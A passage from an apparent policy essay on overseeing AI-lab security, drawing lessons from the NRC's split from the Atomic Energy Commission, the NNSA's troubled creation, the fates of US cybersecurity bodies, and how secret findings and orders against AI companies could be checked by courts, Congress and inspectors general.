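From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics argued that it put promotion ahead of safety. In the early 1970s, hearings revealed that the commission's own experts doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and that managers had played down those doubts. Congress split the agency in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another body.

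The split removed the conflict from the law, but many of the staff moved to the NRC, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year because they suspected cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay.

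Still, the NRC now requires plants to undergo mock attacks, which an agency that also had to promote reactors would be unlikely to do. SAFE-AI would sit in the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. It would therefore have roughly the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1974, although a board with its own legal powers would give it some protection.

The second reorganisation followed a 1999 House committee report that China had stolen designs for American nuclear weapons. Investigators also found that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had copied secret weapons codes onto portable tapes. Lee later pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling secrets, but prosecutors never proved espionage. A presidential advisory panel said the Energy Department, which owned the laboratory, could not reform itself. Congress responded by creating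 the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the department, which began work in March 2000.

Security failures continued. Two hard drives with weapons secrets went missing at Los Alamos that spring and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2006 police found secret documents from the laboratory in a trailer during a drug investigation. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its weapons-grade uranium. Some security cameras there had been broken for months. Federal staff on site knew about the repair backlog but believed they could not step in under a newer, hands-off approach to contractors.

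A panel created by Congress concluded in 2014 that the reform had failed to produce the agency Congress intended. It blamed unclear lines of authority, with two sets of officials in the same department giving orders, and recommended reversing much of the separation. Congress kept the agency, and a review published in 2020 found that management had improved but problems remained.

These reviews covered much more than security, and nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without the change. But both cases suggest that a new AI overseer would need a clear right to order repairs more than a new name. The NRC gained a separate purpose and clear power over the plants, and it improved, though slowly. The newer agency still had to produce weapons as well as guard them, and its staff were unsure when they could give a contractor an order.

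### Which bodies last

A company planning a secure data centre needs to know who will inspect it in five years, but American cybersecurity bodies have offered little certainty lately.

| Body | What created it | Main source of money | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Presidential memorandum, 1952 | Congress, mostly in secret budgets | Still the main signals-intelligence agency |
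| CISA | Law, 2018 | Congress | Has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | Homeland Security | Lost all its members in January 2025 |
| CAISI | Commerce Department decision | Congress | Got a new name and remit in 2025; has about 30 staff |
| NRC | Law, 1974 | Mostly fees from the industry | Still licensing plants; lost a commissioner to dismissal in 2025 |
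| Chemical-plant programme | Law with an expiry date | Congress | Lost its legal authority in 2023 |

CISA had about 3,400 employees in early 2025, before resignation offers, dismissals and transfers reduced its staff. The law that established the agency protected its existence but not its size. An AI company that relied on CISA for advice could still contact it, but might find nobody there who knew the company's systems. Companies also lost legal protection for sharing information about attacks when a law that shielded them from lawsuits lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown.

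The NSA has lasted because presidents and generals want its intelligence every day. That makes it a durable source of expertise, but helping AI companies might not stay a priority if a war starts and the same specialists are needed for other work.

Regulators aren't guaranteed to last either. Besides the programme that lapsed, the health-privacy office kept its powers but lost investigators, and the phone regulator reversed its security ruling after ten months. The NRC has lasted much better. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that almost 200 of its roughly 2,800 staff had left that year, a much smaller share than CISA lost. Industry fees may have helped, but so did the licence requirement. A nuclear plant can't legally operate without a licence, so its operator has a reason to want a working regulator. AI companies would have the same reason if they needed a licence to train frontier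 models.

Independence is harder to secure. The president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before his fixed term ended, without giving a cause. The fixed terms proposed for SAFE-AI's board would protect its members only as far as the courts are willing to enforce them.

### What has to stay secret, and who could check it

Both kinds of overseer have good reasons to keep some findings secret. If an inspector published the finding that a company's traffic cap failed on certain servers, thieves would know which servers to target, and repairs could take months. Publishing an intelligence warning may reveal its source. Companies would also be more reluctant to admit problems if they expected the press to report them.

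But those reasons only justify hiding details that an attacker can still use, not how many companies an overseer reviewed, what standard it applied, how many failed, or how long repairs took. An overseer can also publish more once a company has fixed a fault. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft is a good model.

Courts can review a secret decision without publishing the evidence. In 2012 the president ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic says the letter it got from the Commerce Department in June gave no specific details of the danger, which would be less than the court required for Ralls. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a company may prefer to negotiate with officials who will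 judge its next model. The first lawsuit over the Commerce Department's order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, according to Rasser.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government send a written finding to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours of restricting a model, which would let Congress learn of the order without waiting for a lawsuit. It also proposes that the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it, and that the criteria for such orders be public. The same rules would suit an order to stop training until a company had secured its weights. However, 30 days is too short for serious repairs, so renewal should be possible when an inspector confirms that the fault remains.

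Inspectors general are probably the best check on routine work, because they can read secret files without waiting for a complaint. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not finished putting its controls on insiders in place, and the NRC's inspector general exposed the reason for the delay at Davis-Besse. An inspector general for AI security could compare the overseer's private findings with what it made companies fix, and publish the totals. The inspector general would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate those who had sued.
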